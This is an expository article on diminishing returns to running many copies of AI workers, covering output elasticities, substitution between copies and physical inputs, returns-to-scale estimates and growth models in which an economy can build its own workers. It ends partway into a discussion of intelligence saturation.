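# Diminishing returns to duplicating AI workers

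## What it means to add copies of an AI worker

An AI worker is software that does work a person would otherwise do at a computer, such as writing code, answering customers or checking contracts. Because it is software, its owner can run many instances, or copies, at once, on as many machines as the owner can pay for. The question of diminishing returns is how much output each additional copy adds, and whether the thousandth adds nearly as much as the first.

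A company that makes industrial pumps might run 100 copies of an AI worker to design parts, answer enquiries and schedule repairs. Running 1,000 copies would increase the available hours of work tenfold, from 2,400 a day to 24,000 if they run around the clock, but little else would change. The factory would have the same machine tools and the same single test rig, on which each new design has to run for a week before the company sells it. Customers would want about as many pumps as before. The new copies would have the same training and files as the first 100, so if nobody had recorded why a certain valve keeps failing at a customer's plant, they would lack that information too.

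One advantage of copies over human recruits is that they are all equally able. A company that hires 900 more engineers has to go further down its list of applicants. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that the average ability of researchers has declined as research has drawn in a larger share of the population. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models by Trammell and Korinek (2023), points out that running many copies of the most capable model avoids this decline.

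AI companies already run copies in large numbers. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as saying that the share of its research computing power used to run models for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. Both figures measure inputs to research, not how much more research the companies produced as a result.

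### Marginal product, elasticity and returns to scale

The marginal product of copies is the output that one more copy adds while every other input stays the same. It is hard to compare across firms that measure output in different units, such as pumps and lines of code. Economists therefore often use the output elasticity of copies, which is the percentage rise in output from 1% more copies. An elasticity of 1 means returns are proportional, so doubling the copies doubles output. If the elasticity is constant, multiplying the number of copies by 10 multiplies output by 10 raised to the power of the elasticity.

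| Output elasticity of copies | Output after a tenfold increase in copies | Output per copy, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | the same |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times | 40% |
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 20% |

At an elasticity of 0.3, expanding from 100 copies to 1,000 adds only about as much output as the first 100 produced. Each of the 900 extra copies adds, on average, about a ninth of what each original copy did. The expansion still pays if running a copy costs less than the value of that output.

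The middle row is close to labour's output elasticity in the present economy. In competitive markets each input earns its marginal product, so its share of income equals its output elasticity. In a worked example by Trammell and Korinek, capital receives 33% of income and land 5%, which leaves 62% for labour. This figure describes small changes in the number of human workers, so it is at best a rough guide for copies of an AI worker.

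Many arguments about AI and growth start from constant returns to scale, which means that increasing all inputs in the same proportion increases output in that proportion. CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale*, a chapter of an economics textbook, gives the example of an economy in which output doubles when the workers, factories and machines all double. It does not follow that doubling the workers alone would double output. Osborne warns in *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium* that there is "no direct connection" between returns to scale and how the marginal product of a single input changes.

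The pump maker can have both at once. Suppose its output follows the formula

output = copies^0.6 × equipment^0.4

If the company doubles copies and equipment together, output rises by a factor of 2^0.6 × 2^0.4, which is exactly 2. So the company has constant returns to scale. If it doubles only the copies, output rises by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Nothing has gone wrong with the copies in the second case; each simply has half as much equipment to work with. The usual defence of constant returns, that one could always build an identical second plant next door, is a point about copying the plant as well as its workers. (Decreasing returns to scale would be a further problem. Macmillan's *Returns to scale* reserves the term for cases where output falls short of doubling even though every input has doubled.)

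The formula also assumes that the elasticity stays at 0.6 however many copies the company runs, which matters a great deal for a tenfold increase. Whether it stays constant depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one soon limits what the other can do. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes. The formula is the borderline case, σ = 1.

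A more general formula shows how much this changes. Let N be the number of copies and M the amount of equipment, both as multiples of their starting amounts, and give them equal weight:

output = (½N^ρ + ½M^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The output elasticity of copies starts at 0.5 for every value of σ, so a small trial gives nearly the same result whatever σ is. The results differ more when the number of copies increases tenfold and the equipment stays fixed. With σ = 2, output rises to 4.3 times its original level and the elasticity climbs to 0.76. As σ approaches 1, output approaches 3.2 times its original level and the elasticity stays at 0.5. With σ = 0.5, output rises to only 1.8 times its original level, the elasticity drops to 0.09, and no number of copies can double the original output.

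A company that goes from 100 copies to 110 and likes the result has therefore learned little about how useful 1,000 would be. Evidence on human labour points to the less favourable case. Citing a 2022 study by Gechert and colleagues, Trammell and Korinek put σ between labour and capital at no more than 1 today. The same need not hold between capital and AI workers, and their review focuses largely on what happens once machines can replace people closely enough to push σ above 1.

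### More copies, faster copies and more capable copies

Instead of adding copies, the pump maker could spend the same money on running its 100 copies faster or replacing them with a better model. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* recounts a similar distinction by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who divided superintelligence (systems far beyond human ability) into speed, collective and quality forms. People who talk about a "tenfold AI workforce" often don't say whether they mean more copies, faster copies or a better model, and each has different limits.

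One worker who is ten times as fast is more useful than ten workers at normal speed. Either can do ten separate jobs in a day, but only the fast worker can finish, in that day, a job made of ten steps that each depend on the one before. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, responds to a claim about Anthropic's Mythos model. It distinguishes "serial labor acceleration", in which every employee works X times faster, from "parallel labor acceleration", in which the company has X times as many employees of similar skill. The post rates the parallel kind "much less useful" for the same X.

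Other inputs limit the gains even from faster work. The post models progress in AI research as the speed of labour to the power 0.55 times computing power for experiments to the power 0.45, so staff who work four times as fast with the same computing power make about 2.15 times the progress. These exponents are the author's guess, and the post says the labour exponent could plausibly be 0.3 or 0.7, which would give 1.5 or 2.6 times the progress. If serial speed is worth more than headcount, a laboratory that quadruples its staff without making them faster should expect a smaller gain than whichever of these figures is right.

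Customers can already buy speed separately. Anthropic's documentation page *Fast mode* describes a service that runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the normal output speed, with no change in capability. Willison (2026) noted in *Claude* that when Anthropic introduced the service for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged six times the standard price, or $150 instead of $25 per million tokens of output (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). A customer could have had six jobs done at ordinary speed for the price of one fast job, so the fast one made sense only for someone with a strong need to avoid waiting, perhaps a programmer who cannot continue until the answer arrives. The price has since fallen to $40 per million output tokens on Claude Opus 5.5. Faster output does not shorten the week on the test rig, though.

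Making an AI worker more capable is different from adding copies of it. In the standard growth model, research effort is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers always equal one strong researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead models research as a set of separate tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can perform at all. Efficiency is the research output that AI gets from a unit of computing power on the tasks it can perform, so a gain in efficiency works like adding copies.

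In his model, neither more copies nor greater capability can replace the other for long. If only the number of copies grows, work piles up at the tasks that AI cannot do, and if only capability grows, the same computing power is spread over more tasks. The limit on capability alone follows from the fixed amount of computing power, but the limit on copies alone also depends on the assumption that research tasks are complements. The comparison with Radford makes that assumption intuitively appealing, but nobody has run the experiment with the students.

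A research organization could also spend its AI budget on one larger, well-integrated system instead of many copies. Employers of human researchers have never had this option, because they can only hire separate people, who exchange information slowly. Trammell and Korinek suggest that with a larger system, returns might diminish more slowly, or even increase. If so, estimates from human teams could understate the returns to AI as a whole while still being right about copies.

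### Goods and ideas

How much another copy adds also depends on what it produces. The economist Paul Romer divided the economy into objects and ideas, a distinction that Jones (2019) explains in *Paul Romer*. Objects are rival, meaning that if one person uses a litre of fuel or an hour of a surgeon's time, nobody else can use it. Ideas are nonrival, so any number of factories can use the same blueprint at once without wearing it out.

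Because ideas are nonrival, many people can use the same idea at once, but producing it a second time adds little. If the pump maker's factory repeats last week's work, the company has a second batch of pumps to sell, but if its AI copies repeat last week's design work, it has only a second file with the same drawing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, treats this as the basic difference between production and research. Doubling every input to production at least doubles output, because one can do the same things twice. Doubling every input to research may not, because the repeated work is mostly worthless. Growth models account for this with an exponent λ on simultaneous research effort.

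In practice, much of an AI worker's output is more like a pump than like research, even though Trammell and Korinek describe the output of a query to an AI model as "a non-rival packet of information, not a widget". A reply to one customer about one invoice is information that anyone could in principle read, but it is of no use to the next customer, who needs her own reply. A better test is whether the first copy's result could have served in place of the second's. Replies to customers can't replace one another, so more copies produce more useful replies until the company runs out of customers with questions. But if ten copies arrive at the same new seal design, the company has paid ten times for one design.

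### Labour that output can buy

Diminishing returns to copies affect how a single company budgets. Growth economists care about them because an economy that produces more can turn some of the extra output into more machines, but cannot turn it into more workers in the same way. As long as production needs both, the scarcer input limits how much the other can add. AI workers might remove this difference between machines and workers, since they run on computers, which an economy can build.

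*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published in October 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that the number of AI chips can double each year, while the human population cannot. It also estimates how many workers existing chips amounted to. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, produced an estimated 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through roughly 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5 would equal about 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which gives aFigure of 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. A different method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, gives about 100,000.

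The estimates differ largely because it is hard to define one worker when speed, number and skill all vary together. Epoch AI also limits its figure to tasks that AI could already perform, so it does not mean that OpenAI could have filled 7 million jobs. Even at face value, the number was well under 1% of the world's working population. But it was far larger than the number of people who do AI research. Epoch AI's rough count of all staff at the leading laboratories is perhaps 10,000. The returns to further copies matter most when the number of workers in one occupation grows a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

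Several mechanisms could hold down the returns to adding copies. Adding copies does not add machine tools, sites, energy or other physical inputs. Some steps still need a person, such as an engineer to sign off a design. Other steps have to wait for earlier ones, and a thousand copies working on one product have to keep track of each other's changes. In research, many copies may make the same discovery, and because they all come from one model, they may also share a mistake that none of them notices. In AI research, experiments also need the same computers that the copies run on. The combined strength of these constraints determines whether an economy that can build its own workers would merely grow faster than today's or would enter explosive growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

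## Copying every input, and growth when workers can be built

The replication argument for constant returns to scale is based on building an identical second plant. Suppose the pump maker's first plant makes 10,000 pumps a year, and the second has the same machine tools, another test rig and as many copies of the AI worker. The same inputs in the same arrangement should make the same output, so the company now makes 20,000 pumps a year. It may make more, because the managers might find a better way to use twice the inputs than running two identical plants, such as having each plant specialise in one kind of pump. So doubling every input at least doubles output.

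This argument assumes that the new plant's inputs are identical. That is doubtful for human staff, because newly hired engineers lack their colleagues' years of work on the product. An AI worker's training and files can be copied exactly, so the argument is stronger for AI workers on this point.

The company also has to double every input, including those that don't appear in its accounts. A manager who can settle disputes between departments and spare capacity on the local road both contribute to output. If both plants share one manager, the company has not doubled its inputs, and output can fall short of 20,000 without contradicting the argument. This makes the argument hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any shortfall on an input that nobody counted. It is more useful as a guide to what to check when an expansion produces less than expected.

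Some inputs are in limited supply. If the first plant occupies the only site with cheap power and a rail link, the second has to be built on a worse one. A single company can avoid this by outbidding other users for a good site, but an economy that doubles all its plants can't, because there are no other users to outbid.

Equipment comes in whole units, so the argument covers two plants or three but not one and a half. A company that wants 50% more pumps may have to buy a second test rig and leave it idle half the time. This matters less as the company grows, since going from 40 plants to 41 is an increase of only 2.5%. Inputs that a company needs only once can even make returns increase. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) lists fixed costs and overhead labour among the sources of increasing returns. If 20 of a company's 100 workers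 keep its accounts and the other 80 make one unit each, output is 80. If the company doubles its staff to 200 and still needs only 20 for the accounts, output is 180, or 2.25 times as much. The gain shrinks with size, because those 20 are only 2% of the staff in a company of 1,000.

Limited demand is a different kind of problem because it can make returns diminish in money even when they are constant in pumps. The second plant makes as many pumps as the first, but the company may have to cut its price to sell them. If a 1% price cut raises sales by 4%, selling twice as many pumps means cutting the price by about 16%, and revenue grows to only about 1.7 times its original level. This limit is weaker for the economy as a whole, because if every company builds a second plant, total income doubles and many of the new plants will need pumps.

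### Measured returns to scale

Economists test for constant returns by comparing the growth of an industry's output with the growth of its inputs, each input weighted by its share of costs. If all inputs grow by 1% and output grows by 1%, returns to scale are 1. But companies also expand when their technology improves, which would make returns look larger than they are. Researchers therefore look for expansions with another cause, such as a rise in military spending.

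Basu and Fernald (1997), in *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production*, found approximately constant returns in a typical American industry, meaning a broad category such as chemicals. But the economist Robert Hall had earlier estimated that prices were typically two to four times marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), which with modest profits would imply strongly increasing returns.

Hall had measured output as value added, which is sales minus the cost of materials. Basu and Fernald (1993), in *Constant Returns and Small Markups in U.S. Manufacturing*, showed that this biases the estimates when companies have some power over their prices. If a company sells at 20% above marginal cost, an extra dollar of materials adds $1.20 to the value of its output. Value added subtracts only the dollar that the materials cost, so the other 20 cents are wrongly attributed to labour and capital.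 Basu and Fernald found returns to scale close to 1 when they measured output by sales and counted materials as an input.

Estimates also tend to rise when researchers combine industries into larger groups, and aggregation alone can cause this. For example, two industries might both have constant returns and use 50 units of input each. One makes goods worth $1.20 per unit of input and the other makes goods worth $0.80, so total output is $100. In a boom, 10 more units of input all go to the first industry. Total input rises by 10% and total output by 12%, which gives an estimate of 1.2 for the economy's returns to scale, even though both industries still have constant returns. Output grew faster than input because the economy shifted towards the industry where input is worth more. Basu and Fernald think such differences between industries explain the discrepancies in their results.

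Some of their estimates were well below 1, which would be a problem for the replication argument. They have two reasons for doubting those figures. In the working-paper version, Basu and Fernald (1995) bring up the possibility of replication itself. They also check the estimates against profits, using an identity that relates returns to scale to the markup (the ratio of price to marginal cost):

returns to scale = markup × (1 − profit rate)

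Profit here is the revenue left after paying for every input, including a normal return on capital. In their data from 1959 to 1989, it averaged about 3% of revenue. If returns to scale were 0.8, the markup would have to be 0.8/0.97, or about 0.82, so companies would be selling pumps for 18% less than it cost to make one more, year after year. With returns of 1, the markup is 1.03, which is much easier to believe.

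The same identity is central to a more recent dispute about market power. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates that the average markup in the United States rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61%. *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production, Redux* (Ahmad, Fernald and Khan, 2019) used two sets of industry data covering about 30 years and found constant or slightly decreasing returns. Combined with their profit rate, this implies a markup of about 12%, which under constant returns corresponds to profits of about 11% of revenue. At the same profit rate, a markup of 61% would require returns to scale of about 1.4, and Ahmad and colleagues see no sign of returns that large in the aggregate data.

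Fernald and colleagues show that markup estimates vary greatly with choices that look minor, so it would be unwise to put much weight on any one of them. In one comparison of listed American companies from 1950 to 2016, the markup rose from 1.19 to 1.45 when only direct production costs were counted, but from 1.15 to just 1.17 when selling and administrative costs were included. In American manufacturing, markups inferred from labour nearly doubled between 1970 and 2010, while those inferred from materials fell by half. De Loecker and colleagues find that the median company's markup did not change, so even their figures don't describe a typical firm. The dispute does little harm to the replication argument, because if De Loecker and colleagues are right about markups and profits are modest, true returns to scale are above 1.

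The most detailed recent estimates come from McAdam, Meinen and colleagues (2024), who used the accounts of about 400,000 companies a year in Belgium, France, Italy, Portugal and Spain from 2008 to 2018. In *Returns to scale*, they estimated returns separately for 373 industries and got an average of 0.98. Returns did not differ significantly from constant in 58% of the industries, were decreasing in 32% and were increasing in 10%. The estimates ranged from 0.74 for a category of staffing services to 1.18 for renting out office machinery.

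Limited demand may explain most of the apparent decreasing returns. The accounts record revenue, not the number of pumps, so a company that has to cut its prices to sell more appears to produce less efficiently. When McAdam and colleagues allowed for this, the range narrowed to between 0.98 and 1.08, and only 3% of industries still had decreasing returns. The correction matters for AI workers because the fields they enter first don't have the highest uncorrected figures. These averaged 0.98 in information technology, 0.94 in professional services and 0.91 in administrative services.

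These results support constant returns as a working assumption, but they have limits. The European data leave out agriculture, utilities and real estate, where scarce land and sites would matter most. Industry averages can also hide large differences between companies. *Scalable versus Productive Technologies*, first circulated in 2024, notes that economists know little about how returns to scale vary between firms. All of this evidence also comes from companies that had human staff and grew by ordinary amounts, and none of them multiplied its workforce by 100.

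### Growth when output can buy workers

Constant returns to scale become much more important once an economy can build its own workers. Let output be

Y = A·K^α·N^(1−α)

where K is the stock of machines and buildings, N is the number of copies, A is the level of technology and α is capital's exponent. For now people do none of the work. Copying the software costs almost nothing, so what the economy has to pay for is the computers that the copies run on.

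Let Z be the combined value of the machines and the computers, and suppose that a fraction x of it is always in machines. If the computer for one copy costs p, then K = xZ and N = (1−x)Z/p. Putting these into the formula gives

Y = A·x^α·((1−x)/p)^(1−α)·Z

The exponents α and 1−α add up to 1, so Z appears with no exponent of its own. Doubling the stock doubles output, however large the stock already is. Write q for the output that one unit of the stock yields in a year. If the economy invests a share s of its output, and a fraction δ of the stock wears out each year, then both the stock and output grow at the rate

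g = s·q − δ

Nothing on the right-hand side falls as the stock grows, so growth need not fade.

If the number of human workers is fixed and they can't be copied, output per machine falls as machines are added. Suppose α is 0.4. Doubling the machines then raises output by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 1.3, so output and investment per machine both fall by about a third. Machines still wear out as fast as before, so eventually all investment goes into replacing old ones, and growth can continue only if technology improves.

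Growth that does not fade can still be slow. If $3 of machines and computers yield $1 of output a year, and the economy invests 25% of its output while 5% of the stock wears out each year, growth is 3.3% a year. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) uses a benchmark of 18% a year for a fully automated economy. The figure comes from simulations by Korinek and Suh in which each dollar of stock yields 50 cents of output a year, 10% of the stock wears out each year and the economy invests 56% of its output. If the economy invested 25% and 5% of the stock wore out, 18% growth would require 92 cents of output per dollar of stock. Latham-Proença says he has no credible estimate of that yield for an economy of robots, data centres, mines and factories, so the 18% is a scenario assumption, not a forecast.

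If technology also improves, A rises and each unit of the stock yields more, so q and the growth rate rise too. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. Production alone would then make growth explosive, even if technology improved no faster than it does now.

An economy will build AI workers only when doing so is a better investment than giving the existing people more equipment. In a model that Trammell and Korinek describe, this happens when equipment per person exceeds α/(1−α) times the cost of a machine that does one person's work. If α is 0.4 and such a machine costs $300,000, the threshold is $200,000 of equipment per person. So even if machine workers never became cheaper, ordinary growth in equipment and wages would eventually make them worth building.

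### Adding an input that cannot grow

The result changes if production also needs an input that the economy cannot build, called land here. Output is then A·X^(1−f)·W^f, where X combines everything the economy can build, W is the fixed amount of land, and f is land's share of income.

In the long run X and Y have to grow at the same rate. If X grew faster, each unit of it would yield less output and pay for less investment, which would slow X down; if X grew more slowly, the opposite would happen. Let g_Y be the long-run growth rate of output and g_A the growth rate of technology. Land does not grow, so

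g_Y = g_A + (1−f)·g_Y

which rearranges to g_Y = g_A/f. The smaller the share of the fixed factor, the more each improvement in technology raises growth, because the extra output pays for more machines and more copies, which in turn produce more output.

The table below applies the formula to an economy where technology improves by 1% a year.

| What limits growth | Missing exponent | Long-run growth per year |
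|---|---|---|
| Human labour with a share of 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| A fixed factor with a share of 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| A fixed factor with a share of 0.05 | 0.05 | 20% |
| N^0.8 in place of N, no fixed factor | 0.12 | 8.3% |
| N^0.8 in place of N, and a fixed factor with a share of 0.1 | 0.21 | 4.8% |

The "missing exponent" is 1 minus the sum of the exponents on inputs that output can buy. When human labour is fixed, capital is the only such input. Its exponent is 0.4, so the missing exponent is 0.6 and growth is 1.7%. If AI workers take over everything that people did and only a factor with a share of 0.1 stays fixed, the missing exponent is 0.1 and growth is 10%. In Trammell and Korinek's own example, land has a share of 5% and automation multiplies long-run growth by more than ten.

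A fixed factor of any size also prevents growth from continually accelerating when g_A is steady. The growth rate levels off, though at a high level, and if technology stops improving, growth eventually stops too. Trammell and Korinek still regard the land constraint as a technicality when land's share is small.

The formula gives the long-run growth rate, which an economy can take a very long time to reach. Suppose f is 0.1, 5% of the stock wears out each year, and the stock of machines and computers is growing at 2% a year when copies first replace people. If the economy keeps investing the same share of its output, the stock takes about 76 years to reach 6% growth, halfway to its long-run rate of 10%. An economy that invested much more could start above 10% and slow towards it over decades. The investment share and the yield of the stock therefore usually predict growth in the first few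 decades better than f does.

### A penalty on the number of copies

The last two rows of the table replace N with N^0.8, as if each added copy made the others somewhat less useful. With α at 0.4, the exponent on copies falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. Adding capital's exponent of 0.4 gives 0.88, which is 0.12 short of 1, so growth is 1%/0.12, or 8.3%. The penalty has the same effect on growth as a fixed factor with a share of 0.12, even though the economy can build every input it uses.

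There is good reason to doubt that ordinary production has such a penalty. A thousand copies working in one plant might well get in each other's way. If their combined effort were worth 1,000^0.8, they would do the work of 251 independent copies. But the company could divide them among ten plants of 100 copies, each doing the work of about 40 independent copies, for a total of 398. This division has a limit, because below some size a plant cannot keep its own test rig busy. Once the company finds the best size, it can expand by building more plants of that size, and doubling both copies and equipment then doubles output.

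The penalty would persist across the whole economy only if plants with separate staff and equipment still got in each other's way. Competition for scarce sites could cause this, but the formula already has a separate term for fixed factors such as sites. Another possible cause, repeating each other's work, affects research but not making pumps. Some jobs, such as writing a single large program, are also hard to divide among separate teams.

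The European estimates support the same conclusion. The growth formula leaves out purchased materials, which McAdam and colleagues count as an input, so its exponents are not directly comparable with their estimates. If materials make up half of costs, exponents that sum to 0.88 in the formula would appear as returns to scale of 0.94 in their data. Their lowest estimate after allowing for limited demand is higher, at 0.98. Even where returns decrease within a company, output can grow as new companies enter. McAdam and colleagues point out that industries with decreasing returns are likely to have many companies, because a large company struggles to compete with small ones, and cite catering and consulting as examples.

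Measured returns cannot show how fast an automated economy would grow, however, because for many industries the data cannot distinguish a true figure of 0.98 from one of exactly 1. On the same assumption about materials, 0.98 would mean a missing exponent of 0.04 and long-run growth of 25% a year, while 1 would mean no ceiling on growth. The data do make it hard to defend a large general penalty on copies in ordinary production.

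### What still has to be scarce

Building workers removes the human labour constraint only if those workers can replace people in every task production needs. If people keep a quarter of the work they do now, human labour's exponent falls from 0.6 to 0.15, and long-run growth is 6.7% a year when technology improves at 1% a year. If they keep half, growth is 3.3%. Latham-Proença's calculator gives higher figures for the same two cases, 12.1% and 7.7%, because growth in it rises smoothly from 2% to 18% as automation spreads, and the remaining human work is not treated as a permanent fixed factor. Both methods hold the importance of the remaining tasks constant. If tasks are stronger complements than this implies, the ones left to people would hold growth back further.

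Growth also depends on which tasks people keep. If machines and AI workers can build more machines and computers unaided, the stock can keep growing even while consumer goods still need human labour. In one case that Trammell and Korinek consider, consumption then grows at α times the growth rate of the stock. With α at 0.4 and the stock growing by 18% a year, consumption would grow by about 7% a year. They set this case aside because it requires σ to be exactly 1 in the production of consumer goods. If σ is lower, the shortage of people eventually limits consumption, however many machines there are.

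Once people are no longer necessary, the next scarcest input limits growth. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%, with no noticeable rise, and they think a hard resource limit is unlikely in the foreseeable future. But they consider it optimistic to assume that resources won't slow growth at all, so they give land a constant share in their formula. Today's low share reflects an economy in which the number of people limits how much land, energy and ore can be used. With a hundred times as many workers, demand for these resources would be far higher, and today's share may be a poor guide to their value.

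## Physical inputs that do not grow with the number of copies

A company can run more copies of an AI worker as soon as it rents more computers, but a factory, a mine or a power station takes years to build. For some time, therefore, copies could multiply while machines, energy and land stayed almost as they were. Economists often study such cases with the constant-elasticity production function, in which σ stays the same however lopsided the mix of inputs becomes. With equal weights, it is the earlier formula for copies and equipment:

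output = (½N^ρ + ½M^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

M now includes energy and land as well as equipment. N, the number of copies, and M both start at 1, but only N grows.

With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to

output = 1/(½/N + ½/M)

The second term in the brackets stays at 0.5 because M does not change. The first term starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 with 10 copies and 0.005 with 100. Output therefore rises from 1 to 1/0.55 = 1.82 with 10 copies and to 1/0.505 = 1.98 with 100. Even if the first term fell to zero, output would reach only 1/0.5 = 2, and 10 copies bring it to 91% of that limit.

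With σ at 1, output is the square root of N × M. Output can grow without limit, but each doubling takes four times as many copies. With σ at 2, output is (½√N + ½√M)². As copies multiply, the part that depends on M matters less, and each further copy adds almost as much as the one before.

| σ | Output with 10 copies | Output with 100 copies | Added by the 101st copy | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
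| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | 0.05 | none |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | 0.27 | none |

In the last row, 100 copies with no physical inputs would still produce 25. That is impossible for pumps, which contain metal, but more plausible for legal advice that clients get online.

For any σ below 1, the ceiling as a multiple of starting output is

ceiling = (physical share)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

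where the physical share is the part of income that goes to machines, energy and land at the start. If that share is one half, the ceiling is 1.35 at σ = 0.3, 2 at σ = 0.5, 5 at σ = 0.7 and 512 at σ = 0.9. The last of these hardly matters in practice, since even a million copies would raise output only 88-fold. So it is not enough to know that σ is below 1. A ceiling is a serious constraint only if σ is well below 1.

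### Estimates for human labour and capital

The closest available evidence is the large literature on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between human labour and capital. Economists usually infer σ from what companies spend. If σ is 1, an input's share of costs stays the same when its price changes. If σ is below 1, companies can't easily replace an input that has become more expensive, so its share rises with its price.

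*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) compares American factories in high-wage and low-wage areas, using a census of more than 180,000 plants. If σ is 0.4, a factory that faces 10% higher wages will have about 4% more equipment per worker and spend about 6% more on labour relative to equipment. High wages might also reflect better technology or more skilled workers, so the paper repeats the comparison using wage differences with other causes, such as the local climate (people accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant). Both comparisons gave a σ within a plant of roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

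An industry can adapt more than a single plant can. When wages rise, goods from factories that rely on equipment become relatively cheaper and customers buy more of them, even if no factory changes its methods. In the simplest version of Oberfield and Raval's model,

σ for the industry = (1 − χ) × σ within plants + χ × elasticity of demand

The index χ measures how much factories differ in their reliance on equipment. It is 0 if they all use the same mix of inputs, and 1 if some use only equipment and the others only labour. In 1987 it averaged about 0.1. The elasticity in the last term averaged 2.9 after an adjustment for purchased materials. If σ is 0.4 within factories, it is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 2.9, or 0.65, for the industry. Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing as a whole, but the figure could be as low as 0.35 after allowing for factories opening and closing.

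In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the value of 1 that economists often assume for convenience. But researchers are more likely to publish positive, statistically significant results, and an imprecise study gets such a result only if its estimate is large. An estimate of 0.2 is enough when the standard error is 0.1, but it has to be about 0.8 when the standard error is 0.4. Without this bias, precise and imprecise studies should report the same σ on average, so researchers can estimate the bias and remove it by measuring how much higher the estimates from imprecise studies are.

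In the discussion-paper version, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) report that this correction lowers the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to methods they consider better, such as comparing industries instead of countries, lowers it to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval that extends to 0.6. They acknowledge that other researchers may disagree about which methods are best.

Both studies put σ well below 1, but they leave the ceiling on output very uncertain. With equal weights, output could rise by at most a third if σ is 0.3, and at most fivefold if it is 0.7.

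### Why copies may be different

These estimates describe people, who do physical as well as mental work. A factory that loses its welders loses both manual labour and judgement, and it can replace the manual labour with a robot arm. AI copies supply only the judgement. It may be harder to replace equipment with copies than with people, or easier if cheap judgement saves a great deal of steel and machine time, and the estimates for human labour don't show which.

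The estimates also come from small differences in wages, which vary between American cities by far less than a factor of 10. Oberfield and Raval treat their estimate as describing how the mix of inputs responds to a small change in wages, and they deliberately avoid assuming a formula for total output. Using the estimate to predict the effect of 100 times as many copies requires assuming that σ stays constant over that whole range. Even for human labour, σ varies from place to place. An earlier working paper with the same title (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) found a substantially higher σ in less-developed countries.

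The mix of products also affects σ. The index χ was small because factories in the same industry tend to resemble each other. It would be higher in an economy that has both software companies, which own little equipment, and steelworks, which own a lot. σ would then depend more on how readily customers substitute one product for another. They switch readily within an industry, but Oberfield and Raval's estimates of the elasticity of substitution between industries centre on 1. If the same is true of software and steel, a shift in spending towards software would push σ up towards 1 but not past it.

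A more fundamental objection is that the estimates take existing production methods as given, while abundant cognitive labour could change those methods. Copies at the pump maker might find a design that needs half as much machining, or develop a simulation accurate enough that most new designs no longer need a week on the test rig. The company would then be substituting cognitive labour for equipment, which is what a higher σ means.

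Oberfield and Raval model a form of redesign in which inventors develop technology to suit the new wages. If σ is below 1 with existing technology, it rises as technology adapts but stays below 1, so redesign eases the shortage of equipment without removing it. Even at σ = 1, with equal weights, 100 times as many copies would raise output only tenfold. But the model is about human inventors who respond to wages, whereas copies would do the inventing as well as the ordinary work, so it gives only weak grounds for ruling out values above 1.

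Redesign also needs equipment and time. Engineers will trust the simulation only after comparing its results with tests of real pumps on the rig. A design that calls for different machine tools can't be used until the company has bought them. If the company replaces only the 5% of its machines that wear out each year, 77% will still be the old kind after five years. It could scrap good machines early, but somebody would have to make the replacements. Oberfield and Raval found a similar delay when they followed the same plants over time. Their estimates of σ were 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run, though both are imprecise.

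### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, argue that the whole economy faces a ceiling of this kind. They use the robotics term "effector" for anything that acts on the physical world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. Intelligence reduces the waste in how people use effectors. Once that waste is gone, the effectors are working at their limits and more intelligence cannot help. For example, smarter controllers can help a car factory make more cars and scrap fewer parts, but the machines still have a maximum speed.

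In their model, the economy combines the output of a physical sector and an intelligence sector. The physical sector includes any job that someone has to do in person, such as surgery, classroom teaching, or construction. AI can take over every task in the intelligence sector, but the physical sector still needs people.

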